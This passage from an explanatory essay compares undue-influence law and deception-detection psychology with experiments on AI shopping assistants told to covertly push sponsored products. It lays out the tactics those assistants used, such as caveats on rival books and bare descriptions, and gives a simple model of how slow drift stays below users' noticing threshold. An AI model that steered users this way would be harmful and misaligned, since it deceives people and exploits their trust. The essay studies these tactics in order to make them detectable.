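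On those findings, her claim was something like a false alarm. A person who has just been betrayed has good reason to suspect that years of affection were preparation for it, but may be wrong. Her diary was little help in establishing what had happened. It mostly covered the weather, housework and television, and Lewison concluded that she had altered some entries after the dispute began. He gave more weight to letters and notes written at the time. A user trying to recall what an assistant advised months ago would have the same difficulty, but the conversations may still exist.

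### Three decades with a psychiatrist

The case of Martin Markowitz is closer to slow manipulation than these disputes, which all centre on a few documents. Markowitz became a patient of the New York psychiatrist Isaac Herschkopf in 1981 and didn't break with him until 2010. According to Bloomberg's *‘Shrink Next Door’ Doctor Is Ordered to Surrender New York License*, Markowitz said Herschkopf took more and more control of his life. Herschkopf engineered a split between Markowitz and his sister and became president of Markowitz's fabric company. He also entertained at Markowitz's summer home in the Hamptons, where visitors thought Herschkopf was the owner and Markowitz was the caretaker.

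Markowitz could see much of this, including who was hosting the parties, but a patient who believes that his psychiatrist is acting for his benefit can find an innocent explanation for almost anything. After their quarrel, he and his sister did not speak for almost three decades, so he also lost one of the people best placed to question those explanations.

In April 2021 a state hearing committee upheld all 16 charges against Herschkopf, including gross negligence, fraudulent practice and exercising undue influence. The charges also concerned two women who had rewritten their wills to benefit him or his family. The committee rejected his arguments that Markowitz and one of the women had stopped being patients and become business clients, and that psychiatric ethics in the 1980s allowed such relationships. A review board upheld the committee's findings later that year, as reported in Bloomberg's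 *Shrink Next Door Psychiatrist Ike Herschkopf Must Surrender License*.

Even after the victim recognized the manipulation, other people were slow to recognize it. Markowitz complained formally to the state in 2016, but the health department brought charges only in 2019, a month after a podcast about the case came out. The podcast's host had spent ten years on the story and found about a dozen former patients. Bloomberg's *The Shrink Next Door’s Other Patients* (2020) describes how roughly two dozen people then contacted him, many with similar accounts. A recurring theme was that Herschkopf found what a patient was angry about and stoked that anger for years. Someone who hears only one such story may put it down to a difficult family, but that is much harder to do after hearing twenty.

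Without the podcast, this case might have left almost no public trace, and other cases must have left none. Court records contain only influence that somebody came to suspect, usually after a loss large enough to justify paying lawyers, so they omit people who never suspected anything and left no suspicious heirs. Allcard sued, Tate's executors sued, and action by the banks brought the cases of Bundy and the wives to court. The cases therefore show that trust can hide influence for months or decades, but not how often people notice it or how long noticing usually takes.

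### Four factors, and which of them outsiders can see

California's Probate Code used the term "undue influence" without defining it, so in 2009 the San Francisco court began a study, published as *Undue Influence* (Quinn, Goldman and colleagues, 2010). According to Quinn and Heisler's *Undue Influence* (2019), the study found the same four elements in legal writing and in social-services research: the victim's characteristics, the influencer's power, the tactics used and an unfair outcome. A statutory definition based on these elements took effect in 2014.

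The statute, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Welfare and Institutions Code*, defines undue influence as excessive persuasion that overcomes a person's free will and results in inequity. Courts must consider all four factors, and an unfair result alone is not enough to prove undue influence. The right-hand column below is a judgement drawn from the cases above, not part of the statute.

| Factor | Examples of evidence in the statute | What an outsider can usually see |
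|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability of the victim | Illness, age, emotional distress, isolation, dependency, and whether the influencer knew | Age and often illness; distress and dependency mainly to people close by |
| Apparent authority of the influencer | Being a relative, carer, doctor, lawyer, spiritual adviser or expert | Nearly always visible |
| Actions or tactics | Controlling information or contact with others, affection, intimidation, haste, secrecy | Mostly hidden, though haste may show in documents |
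| Equity of the result | Economic loss, departure from earlier intentions or habits, value given against services received | Visible in deeds, accounts and earlier wills |

With an AI assistant, the tactics may be the easiest factor to examine, because a complete log preserves every word the assistant wrote. The judges in Bundy had to reconstruct a sitting-room conversation from the memories of the people present. Even a complete log, though, does not show which facts the assistant left out or who was paying for the recommendation. Vulnerability could be harder for an outsider to judge, because people tell an assistant about debts and illnesses that they hide from their families. The fourth factor includes any departure from the person's earlier conduct, which purchase records would show. Researchers can base measurable signals of steering on this factor.

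### Would the doctrine reach an assistant?

Sachs said that courts had often found a relationship of trust where one person relied on another's advice, the adviser knew this, and the adviser benefited from the transaction or had some other interest in it. A firm that runs an assistant and earns commission on sales would seem to fit this description. Sachs also required a special quality of confidence, which he refused to define, and he distinguished a bank that explains a document from one that advises whether signing it is wise. By that standard, an assistant that lists mortgage rates is quite different from one that answers "Should I take this loan?"

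A firm can replace the model behind an assistant, or start accepting payments from sellers, without changing the assistant's name or manner. Users would probably keep trusting the assistant because of advice they received before the change, much as Bundy's trust in Head's predecessor carried over to Head.

An abuse of trust can benefit someone other than the person who is trusted, so an assistant's influence could be abusive even if the assistant gains nothing. Head gained nothing personally from Bundy's signature, and the court looked at the bank's interest. New York's rules on medical misconduct, in the New York State Education Department's *Article 131a*, cover exploiting a patient for the financial gain of the doctor or a third party. The analogy is weaker when nobody profits from a particular choice. For example, a system trained to win approval might make a user more dependent on it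 without any sale, gift or contract for a court to undo.

The requirement that a transaction call for explanation is the part of the doctrine that fits slow manipulation worst. In the invented example of a partner's product, forty weeks of steering cause about eight extra purchases, each a reasonable choice among comparable products. Lord Justice Lindley held in *Allcard* that when a gift is small, the claimant needs some proof that the trusted person actually used their influence. A court would probably treat an everyday purchase the same way. The doctrine would be more useful if an assistant had talked someone into moving their life savings.

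Steering often benefits the user as well as the commercial partner, as when the user gets decent shoes and the partner gets a sale. The UK Supreme Court considered a similar mix of benefits in an English loan case, *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank* (June 2025), which Hill (2025) includes in the survey *Undue Influence*. The court held that a bank must take the protective steps set out in *Etridge* when it can see that more than a trivial part of a couple's joint loan will pay off the debts of one of them, even if the other also benefits.

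### What Article 5 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. For the ban to apply, the technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A parallel ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation.

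As in the English cases, the victim need not have noticed anything. The Act's preamble expressly includes techniques people are unaware of, as well as those they recognise but cannot resist. Nobody has to prove that the firm intended harm.

But Article 5 is otherwise more demanding. In an English court, a claimant can show a relationship of trust and a strange transaction, and the other side then has to explain them. Under Article 5, trust does not shift the burden, so a regulator has to identify the technique and show how it affected people's decisions, including what they would otherwise have decided. Lloyds Bank might well have escaped a rule like this, because Head used no trick and Bundy might have signed anyway.

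Article 5 has the advantage that a regulator can act before anyone has suffered a loss, and can consider the system's effect on a whole group of users. In extreme cases the fine can reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. With slow manipulation, the difficulty is likely to be showing that it meets the threshold of significant harm. The preamble's passage on exploiting vulnerable people mentions harms that accumulate over time, but the preamble also states that common and lawful advertising practices are not in themselves manipulative. Eight purchases of a slightly worse coffee would hardly count as significant harm to one person, but it is less clear how a regulator should treat those purchases if a million people each made them.

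## How trust and gradual change lower suspicion

Court cases show that people can miss an abuse of trust for years, but judges rarely need to explain why the victim missed it. Psychologists have proposed two explanations relevant to slow manipulation. People tend to believe what they hear until something makes them doubt it, and they judge new things against what they have recently become used to. The evidence for the first explanation is strong, but the evidence for the second is weaker, and serious problems have emerged with its best-known experiments.

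### How often people catch a lie

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled research from 206 documents in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths as they heard them, without training or special aids. On average they were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They correctly identified 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths.

On average, people label 47% of lies as lies (hits) and 39% of truths as lies (false alarms). These rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.2, which is a rough figure because it treats averages from many experiments as if they came from one. Bond and DePaulo are slightly more positive, pointing out that individual judges differ so little in accuracy that the average advantage over guessing is sizeable by comparison, and that the effect is fairly ordinary by the standards of social psychology. People seem to have some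 ability to detect lies, but it would be of little use to someone deciding whether to believe a particular statement.

The National Communication Association, an American scholarly society, describes the 54% figure as very consistent, with nearly all studies falling within ten percentage points of it. Police officers do no better than college students, and training people to read body language helps little. People's confident judgements are no more likely to be correct than their hesitant ones. This evidence suggests that users of a text-based assistant lose little by having no face or voice to study.

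In one respect, these experiments probably overstate people's ability to detect lies. Participants know that some of the statements are lies, and their only task is to find them. Someone asking an assistant which running shoes to buy hasn't been told to look for lies, so the 47% is closer to the rate at which people notice lies when asked to look than to the rate at which they notice them unprompted.

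Most of the experiments also use equal numbers of lies and truths. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) examines the effects of this convention by reanalysing Bond and DePaulo's data. Everyday conversation is not split so evenly. If only one statement in a hundred were a lie, judges who kept their laboratory habits would be right about 61% of the time. Someone who believed everything would be right 99% of the time and would avoid accusing dozens of honest people. Believing others is therefore sensible when lies are rare, even though it means missing every lie.

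### Does knowing someone well help?

The communication researchers Steven McCornack and Malcolm Parks argued in 1986 that growing closer to a partner mainly makes people more confident that they could tell if the other were lying. In their model, this confidence makes people readier to believe their partner, and so more likely to miss a lie. Their research on dating couples supported the model, finding that closeness raised people's confidence more than their accuracy.

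McCornack then worked with Timothy Levine, a graduate student at the time, on an experiment that made some participants suspicious. Levine recalls that even the highly suspicious ones leaned towards believing what they heard.

Someone who has used the same assistant every day for a year may feel a similar confidence. They know its tone, have seen it make mistakes, and may assume they would spot anything odd. Familiarity could help, because a regular user knows better than a newcomer what the assistant normally recommends. But that knowledge is useful only while the assistant's normal behavior stays the same. If its recommendations have been changing gradually for months, the user's idea of what is normal may have changed too.

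### Truth-default theory

Levine developed these findings into truth-default theory. In IAI's *When to believe lies*, he explains that people tend to believe others unless something arouses their suspicion. Without a motive or trigger, the question of honesty doesn't consciously come to mind, so they believe the speaker without weighing the evidence.

Several things can make a person stop believing a speaker by default. They may learn that the speaker has a motive to lie, notice behaviour that looks dishonest, hear a statement they already know to be false, or get a warning from somebody else. An assistant engaged in slow manipulation could avoid most of these triggers, because its motive is hidden by definition, its manner need not change, and everything it tells the user can be true. Outside warnings are harder to prevent, such as a newspaper report that the firm behind the assistant takes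 commission from a shoe company.

Levine's *Automated Trust* (2026) applies the theory to AI, beginning with students who used references that an AI system had made up. He considers fact-checking the best way to find out whether information is accurate, but people who have no reason to doubt information don't check it. A check would have revealed the students' mistake, since the references did not exist. Checking is much less effective against an assistant that steers users by choosing which true facts to mention.

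The theory also doesn't specify how large a change in someone's behaviour has to be to act as a trigger, which matters for slow manipulation. If a partner who is always home by six comes home at midnight, most people will wonder why. If the partner comes home two minutes later each evening, the same change takes six months, and it is much less clear when anyone would start to wonder.

### When advisers admit a conflict of interest

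Telling people about an adviser's motive should break the default, and many professions require advisers to disclose conflicts of interest for roughly this reason. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested how such disclosure affects advisers and clients. Participants acting as clients earned money by estimating the value of the coins in a jar, which they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers examined the jar more closely and sent each client a suggestion. Some advisers earned more when the client's estimate was accurate. Others earned more when it was high, and the researchers told only some of their clients about this arrangement.

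Clients who knew about their adviser's conflict of interest generally did not discount the advice as much as they should have. Disclosure also made the advice worse, because it led advisers to exaggerate more. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may feel morally licensed to exaggerate because the client has had fair warning, and that they may also do so strategically because they expect the client to discount the advice.

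An invented example shows how these effects combine. A jar holds $15, and an adviser with an undisclosed conflict of interest suggests $18. If the client knew about the conflict, the same adviser would suggest $23. A cautious client who takes $3 off the $23 gets $20, which is further from the truth than the $18 a naive client accepts.

Clients discount too little because knowing that an adviser wants a high estimate helps them see which way to correct but not how far. Once they have a figure in mind, their own estimate also tends to stay near it. Users of an assistant could be worse off. If the firm behind it has commercial arrangements with dozens of sellers, users who see only a general notice about "partners" don't even know which recommendations to correct. They would be like Ana, the coffee buyer who noticed that her assistant was selling her something but was wrong about what.

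Disclosure may also make clients trust the advice less yet feel more obliged to follow it, because turning it down can then look like an accusation. This pressure would probably be weaker with software, which people can ignore without seeming rude.

Researchers disagree about how generally disclosure backfires. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, a follow-up by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), again found that disclosure could lead advisers to give more biased advice and that clients did not discount the advice enough to compensate. Cain and Banker (2020) acknowledge in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that other laboratory experiments find positive effects, and that feedback, sanctions and professional norms may reduce the perverse effects. But they reply that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying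 on purpose. A real doctor with a conflict of interest may sincerely believe in the treatment they recommend, so the patient sees no sign of a lie.

In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They also conclude that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. But competition can only discipline advisers if clients eventually find out who advised them badly. A researcher can check advice about a coin jar by counting the coins, but nobody tells a shopper which shoe would have been best.

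Only part of this research applies to AI. The finding about clients probably does, since it concerns how people correct for a bias they know about. The finding about advisers depends on human feelings of moral licence and on strategy, and there is no particular reason to expect an assistant to exaggerate because its operator added a label. But an assistant trained to increase sales might still come to exaggerate if the label reduced sales and pushier recommendations made up the loss.

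### Approving exaggerations that grow in small steps

Disclosure and most of the triggers in Levine's theory happen at a particular moment, but slow manipulation may never include such a moment. In *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, Gino and Bazerman (2009) set out to test directly whether people accept misconduct more readily when it develops gradually. The design suits the question well, but the results are no longer safe to rely on because Bazerman has withdrawn his support for them.

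Participants looked at photographs of a jar that held about $10 in pennies and decided whether to approve an estimate of the amount. To approve it, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10% of the true value. One group saw accurate estimates for ten rounds, then a jump to about $14 in the eleventh. Another group saw the estimates rise by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14 in the eleventh. Both groups judged the same inflated estimates in the last six rounds, so any difference between them in those rounds had to come from what they had seen earlier.

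In the first study, approvers earned 4% of each estimate they approved. In one round out of ten, chosen at random, the computer checked the estimate and charged them $5 if they had approved one that was too far off. Approving an inflated $14 estimate therefore earned them 56 cents and cost them 50 cents on average. Participants who noticed the inflation still had a slight financial reason to approve the estimate, so approval alone could not show that they had failed to notice. Gino and Bazerman changed the payments in later studies to address this problem.

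| Study | What earned the approver money | Approved after a gradual rise | Approved after a sudden jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approving, with a risk of a penalty | 52% | 24% |
| 2 (two rounds only) | Approving, with a risk of a penalty | 43% | 12% |
| 3, with incentives | Approving, with a risk of a penalty | 56% | 32% |
| 3, without incentives | A fixed fee, whatever they decided | 31% | 16% |
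| 4 | Judging correctly whether the estimate was accurate | 19% | 3% |

Study 4 would be the most relevant to whether people notice, since its participants lost money by approving a bad estimate. Study 2 also tested whether people's beliefs had changed. After twelve rounds, participants made their own estimates of jars that still held about $10. Those who had seen the gradual rise averaged $11.14, compared with $10.23 for those who had seen the jump. On these figures, gradual exaggeration had raised people's honest estimates by about a dollar, but they remained well below the $14 that participants had been asked to approve.

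Bazerman's statement appears on the Many Co-Authors page *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed*, where Francesca Gino's co-authors can report the source of a joint paper's data. In February 2025 he wrote that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, which did not confirm the original results, and that he no longer stood by the paper's claims. He also reported that Gino had been involved in collecting the data for all four studies, that he had never had access to the raw data, and that he lacked the data needed to reproduce the results.

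Three months later Harvard revoked Gino's tenure. According to GBH News' *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025), the university had begun investigating her work in 2023, after behavioural scientists raised concerns on their blog, Data Colada. *After Losing Tenure, Francesca Gino Maintains Her Innocence* (Byrne, 2025) reports that Gino denies any academic misconduct.

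The failed replication is a more direct reason to doubt the 2009 data than her dismissal, which does not by itself show that anything was wrong with them. It leaves the percentages in the table without reliable support, so they are not a sound basis for estimating how many people would miss a slow change in an assistant's advice. However, one failed replication doesn't prove that gradual change makes no difference.

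### Judgements that follow recent examples

There is firmer evidence that people's standards shift with what they have recently seen. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each one was blue. For some students, blue dots became much rarer after the first 200, and these students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Students who saw a steady mix kept the same standard.

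The effect persisted even when the researchers told participants that blue dots would definitely become rarer, asked them to be consistent, or paid them for consistency. It also appeared with more complicated judgements. As threatening faces became rarer, participants found neutral faces more threatening. In another study, participants acted as members of an ethics board and rejected more ambiguous research proposals as unethical ones became rarer.

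In all these cases, the thing people were looking for became less common. Slow manipulation makes slanted recommendations more common, so the closest parallel is the study in which Levari and colleagues increased the number of blue dots. The effect then reversed, and participants became less likely to call a dot blue. By analogy, a user who receives more and more slanted advice might need a stronger slant to find any single answer suspicious. But the team tested the reversal only with coloured dots, so applying it to advice is a large extrapolation.

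People's standards shifted whether blue dots became rare gradually or all at once, so gradualness is not what makes people adapt. But a slow change might let them adapt as they go, so that they never face a large difference between what they are used to and what they see.

Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, reproduced the dot result in a preregistered online experiment, one whose plan was published before data collection. The replication was not fully independent, because Levari also worked on the original study. They also found that the effect reversed when participants learned after each answer whether they had been right. These participants became less willing to call a dot blue as blue dots became rarer.

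Lyu and colleagues think that people keep track of different things with and without feedback. Without feedback, people who notice they are saying "no" more and more often may compensate by saying "yes" more easily. With feedback, they see that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, so they become more cautious about saying "yes". In both situations, the threshold for saying "yes" moved while d′ stayed much the same.

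Feedback is therefore not a simple fix for shifting standards. The researchers connect their result with simulated airport baggage screening, where people missed many more guns and knives when weapons became rare. A user who regularly checked an honest assistant's advice and found nothing wrong would reasonably learn that suspicion was a waste of time. If the assistant later began steering them, they might well have stopped checking by then.

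### A running average

A simple model shows how adapting to recent advice could let a large change go unnoticed. The idea that people judge things against what came before is old, and Levari and colleagues cite earlier work on it, including Harry Helson's 1964 adaptation-level theory. This model is an illustration with invented numbers, not a measured law.

Suppose a user compares this week's advice with a running average of past advice. After each comparison, the average moves towards the new advice by a fraction α of the gap between them. With α = 0.1 it moves a tenth of the way, so advice from seven weeks ago counts for about half as much as this week's. Now let the advice drift by δ each week. If this week's gap is g, the user's adjustment reduces it to (1 − α)g, and next week's drift adds δ:

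next gap = (1 − α)g + δ

The gap grows until the weekly adjustment, αg, cancels the weekly drift, δ. It therefore settles at g = δ/α.

In the example of a weekly choice among five products, the advice drifts by 1 percentage point a week for 40 weeks. With α = 0.1, the gap approaches 1/0.1 = 10 points but never exceeds it. A user who reacts only to a gap of 15 points or more never reacts, even though the advice ends up 40 points from where it began. If the assistant made the whole change in the first week, the same user would face a gap of 40 points and react at once.

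| Week | Distance of drifting advice from its starting point | Gap the user perceives under drift | Gap the user perceives after a single 40-point jump in week 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 point | 1.0 | 40.0 |
| 10 | 10 points | 6.5 | 15.5 |
| 20 | 20 points | 8.8 | 5.4 |
| 40 | 40 points | 9.9 | 0.7 |

The last column shows that the user has only about ten weeks to catch even a sudden jump before the new advice seems normal.

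In this model, whether the user notices steering depends on the speed of the change, not the total distance. If the user reacts at a gap of T points, steady steering goes unnoticed as long as δ is no more than α × T. Here that limit is 1.5 points a week, a rate the assistant could keep up indefinitely. Trust raises T. A user who trusts the assistant enough to overlook gaps of up to 30 points would tolerate 3 points a week, and the assistant could cover the 40 points in 14 weeks. A longer memory helps the user notice the change. With α = 0.05, the gap would settle at 20 points if a drift of 1 point a week went on indefinitely, and the user would react in week 28.

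Some of the model's assumptions make detection easier than it would be for real users, who see only individual recommendations and purchases. If they tracked a running average of their purchases, chance alone would make it swing by roughly 10 points, as much as the gap they would be trying to spot. And if Levine is right, most users aren't comparing this week's advice with anything, because nothing has prompted them to.

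The model also understates users' ability to detect manipulation, because it assumes they have nothing to go on except the advice itself. Someone may remember one striking recommendation for years, or already know a lot about a subject such as shoes. No experiment described here measured α or T for people receiving advice, and either could differ greatly for the same person between advice about coffee and advice about a mortgage.

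### What would give the steering away

A user who compared each week's advice with a fixed baseline would see how far it had moved and would react in week 15, but a baseline is hard to hold on to. Levari and colleagues' participants could not keep their standard for "blue" steady even when they were paid to. Lyu and colleagues got a more encouraging result with a second set of materials, shapes ranging from bumpy to rounded. Participants who began with feedback learned the researchers' cutoff, and their standard did not loosen in the usual way when the feedback stopped and the target shape became rare. Being taught an external standard may work better than trying to be consistent. Writing down what one wants and why before asking the assistant would probably work better than relying on memory.

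Another adviser can supply the comparison instead. In the last of their 2011 studies, Cain and colleagues found that clients corrected better for biased advice when they saw it alongside unbiased advice. People seldom seek a second opinion from a human professional, because it takes time and money and they don't want to offend the one they have, but they can ask another assistant the same question in a minute without offending anyone. This helps only if the other assistant isn't drifting in the same direction, as it might be if the same companies paid the firms that make both assistants.

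A user may also discover the steering through a visibly bad outcome, such as a recommended shoe that falls apart in a month. The user then has a reason for doubt without having to compare one week's advice with another's. But an assistant that steers people among comparable products will seldom cause such an outcome, and when one does occur, a trusting user can blame bad luck and keep trusting the assistant, much as Herbert Bundy kept trusting the bank's official after his son's company collapsed.

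## Shopping assistants that favour sponsored products

Most of the evidence so far comes from people dealing with sales clerks, bankers or advisers studying a jar of coins. Since 2024, researchers have also tested AI shopping assistants that secretly favour certain products. In the largest of these experiments, one conversation doubled or tripled the share of people who chose a favoured product. Unless the researchers labelled those products, fewer than a quarter of customers reported any bias.

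### An early test with two products

In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose between two products in a hypothetical purchase after talking to an assistant built on GPT-4. The researchers told the assistant to ask about people's preferences and subtly steer them towards one product without lying, and they varied which product it favoured.

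A product's share of choices was about 36 percentage points higher when the assistant favoured it than when the assistant favoured its rival, which means about 36% of participants would have switched products if the assistant had favoured the other one. If steering was equally effective in both directions, each direction shifted the share by about 18 points compared with no steering.

Despite the paper's title, 61% of participants detected the steering. Many of them followed it anyway, though it had less effect on them than on people who didn't notice. The 61% is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate. An assistant that keeps returning to one of only two products is also fairly easy to notice. Werner and colleagues call their experiment a proof of concept, which seems right.

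### Choosing an e-book

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran a larger and more realistic test in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They recruited 2,012 people in the United States who regularly read e-books, each of whom chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles. Throughout the experiment, participants expected to receive the book they chose, but logistical problems later forced the researchers to pay them its price instead.

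Four groups used a chatbot that ran on one of five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. When a participant asked for, say, a novel about the Second World War, the system found the five closest matches and randomly marked one as sponsored. A fifth group used an ordinary search page, where two of every ten results were sponsored.

The random marking matters because a shop's favoured product may be better or cheaper than the others, and then its popularity would not be evidence of steering. Here the sponsored books were on average no better than the rest. The baseline is about 20%, the rate at which people would have picked a sponsored book without any promotion.

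The search page put sponsored books at the top. One version of the chatbot showed the sponsored book first but used the catalogue's descriptions for every book. In the other three versions, the model wrote the descriptions and had instructions to push the sponsored book.

The "strong persuasion" chatbot had an openly pushy tone, but the researchers told the model never to mention sponsorship or its own intent, so the steering was still covert. For the "subtle persuasion" version, they also told it to avoid raising suspicion. In the labelled version, they warned participants that the chatbot would promote some products and put a "Sponsored" label beside those products.

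| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Reported bias | Sponsored share of the books they named | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Chat, strong persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Chat, strong persuasion with labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Chat, subtle persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

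Putting sponsored books first made little difference. The gap between the search group's 22.4% and the baseline could be due to chance, and the first chat group was only slightly above the baseline. Replacing search with a chatbot therefore had much less effect than telling the chatbot to persuade. The five models did not differ significantly.

Strong persuasion steered choices about 41 points above the 20% baseline, and subtle persuasion about 21 points. The invented user whose assistant shifted their choices by one point a week took about 20 weeks to shift by as much as under subtle persuasion. A model can evidently cause that shift in one conversation, so the main reason to go slowly would be to avoid being noticed.

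### Who noticed, and what they noticed

After choosing a book, participants answered yes or no when asked whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then saw all the books from their session and ticked the ones they thought the assistant had favoured. Detection accuracy is the share of ticked books that were sponsored, and anyone who reported no bias scored zero.

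For example, a participant who made three requests saw 15 books, three of them sponsored. If she ticked four books, including all three sponsored ones, she scored 75%. If she ticked only one book and it was sponsored, she scored 100%, even though she had missed the other two.

A group's average is roughly the share of people who reported bias multiplied by the average score among those people. For strong persuasion, 22.3% times 80.1% gives 17.9%. A low average could therefore mean that few people noticed the bias, or that those who noticed it couldn't identify the right books. In this experiment, the main problem was that people didn't notice. People who reported bias under strong or subtle persuasion usually named the right books, while those in the search group did little better than guessing.

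The survey did not ask people who reported no bias to name a book. Some of them might still have named the right one, as Ben did with his coffee. Asking everyone to guess would have shown how many.

The chat group without persuasion provides an approximate false-alarm rate of 10.7%, which makes it possible to estimate sensitivity (d′):

- strong persuasion: z(0.223) − z(0.107) = −0.76 + 1.24 ≈ 0.5
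- subtle persuasion: z(0.146) − z(0.107) = −1.05 + 1.24 ≈ 0.2

Both values are low. The second is about the same as the rough figure for people judging lies, and it is based on a difference, 14.6% against 10.7%, that could easily be due to chance.

These estimates are probably a little too low, because some people in the comparison group who reported bias may have been right. Their chatbot showed the sponsored book first, and people chose that book slightly more often than chance. If the true false-alarm rate were 8%, d′ would be about 0.6 for strong persuasion and 0.35 for subtle persuasion.

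The books people named suggest that some of the subtle group did notice the steering. In that group, people who reported bias were right about 68% of the books they ticked, compared with 38% in the chat group without persuasion. A yes-or-no question does not show this difference. But even on a generous reading, only about one in ten people in the subtle group both noticed the steering and knew what it favoured.

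Ordinary shoppers might do worse. Everyone in the experiment had agreed to take part in studies involving deception, which could have made them warier. Being asked the question also alerted them that bias was possible.

### Steering by faint praise

To find out how the models steered people, Salvi and colleagues listed eleven tactics, six that promote a book and five that put readers off one. Three AI models checked every book description in the 1,207 persuasion conversations for each tactic. The researchers counted a tactic only when all three models agreed, and the results closely matched human readers' judgements.

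Under strong persuasion, the models almost always used superlatives or emotional language for sponsored books and seldom for the others, a gap of 96 percentage points. They also linked sponsored books to the reader's own tastes more often, by 65 points. They rarely made outright false claims in favour of sponsored books.

Unsponsored books got caveats, such as "some readers found the pacing slow", 55 points more often than sponsored ones. They also got bare descriptions 42 points more often. One example, "A collection of cosmic horror short stories", is accurate but gives no reason to read the book.

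Caveats and bare descriptions were the best predictors of what people chose. The estimated chance of choosing a sponsored book was about 21 percentage points higher when the model attached caveats to every unsponsored book and no sponsored one than when it treated all the books alike. The corresponding difference was 19 points for bare descriptions and 12 for appeals to personal taste. Superlatives had no detectable association with choice, but they were so common that there was little variation to study.

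The researchers did not randomise these tactics, so the tactics may not have caused the choices. Suppose a reader asks for a short, funny novel and the sponsored book is the only short, funny one of the five. Even an honest assistant would warn that the others are long or gloomy, and the reader would probably choose the sponsored book without those warnings. Researchers could settle this by adding caveats at random to otherwise identical descriptions.

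If the tactics do work, people would probably miss them because honest advisers mention drawbacks too, and a reader who doesn't know a book cannot tell whether a caveat about it is fair. The evidence of steering is that the sponsored book hardly ever gets a caveat. A reader would have to compare the descriptions systematically to notice this, though software could easily count the caveats.

When told to persuade subtly, the models used the same tactics, but less strongly. The gap in caveats fell to 38 points, the gap in appeals to personal taste to 33, and the gap in bare descriptions to 8. The researchers had also told the models to keep all descriptions about the same length, but sponsored books still got 29 more words on average, compared with 67 more under strong persuasion. Concealment roughly halved the steering effect.

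### Why the "Sponsored" label barely helped

With the warning and the labels, 55.5% of participants chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% without them, but this difference could be chance. The data are compatible with anything from a 15-point reduction to a 4-point increase, so the labels may have helped modestly. This comparison is also slightly weaker than the others because the labelled group took part about two weeks later, in a second study.

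Only 39.9% of the labelled group reported bias, even though the researchers had told all of them about the promotion. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the label as a fact about the book and did not connect it with the chatbot's arguments. Readers of native advertising have similarly looked at a label and still mistaken the advertisement for an article. Alternatively, participants may not have considered disclosed promotion to be bias. In that case, more than 39.9% of them understood what was happening, but they still chose sponsored books almost as often.

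The labels also barely changed the chatbot's tactics, and the models occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. Readers who see a label know which book to be careful about, but they still have a glowing description of that book and a dull one of each alternative. Like the clients whose advisers admitted a conflict of interest, they know the direction of the bias but can't tell how much to correct for it.

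### Keeping the book after learning the truth

Participants could keep their book or exchange it for a $1 bonus. The researchers then explained the experiment, told them which books were sponsored, and let them choose again.

| Group | Kept the book before the explanation | Kept the book afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Chat, sponsored book first | 30.3% | 27.0% |
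| Chat, strong persuasion | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Chat, strong persuasion with labels | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Chat, subtle persuasion | 38.2% | 33.0% |

Most people who had first kept their book rather than take a dollar still kept it after hearing about the steering. In the strong-persuasion group, 26 of about 152 switched to the dollar, compared with 10 of about 133 in the search group. But nearly two-thirds of all participants had preferred the dollar from the start, although the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. Many of them evidently didn't care much about the book they had chosen, which may have made them easier to steer.

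Salvi and colleagues argue that the chatbots created genuine conviction, because people who had only given in to pressure would have taken the money readily. This argument has some merit, since many people probably got a book they liked. The catalogue came from lists of the decade's best books, and the sponsored book was always one of the five closest matches to the request. Participants in all the groups were about equally confident that their book suited them.

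However, successful manipulation would also leave people content with their choice. A reader who has heard from a chatbot why a thriller is perfect for her still remembers those reasons after learning that someone paid for them. The choice between a book and a dollar also doesn't test whether she would have preferred one of the other four books. The figures also include people who had chosen an unsponsored book and so had less reason to change their minds.

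Resistance is easier to measure because the books were marked as sponsored at random. About 20% of participants would have chosen a sponsored book without promotion, but 61% did under strong persuasion. So about two in three of those who chose one would otherwise have picked a different book. They may have been happy with their choice, but the chatbot had still changed it. A better test of satisfaction would let participants compare neutral descriptions of all five books and swap, or ask them again after they had read the book.

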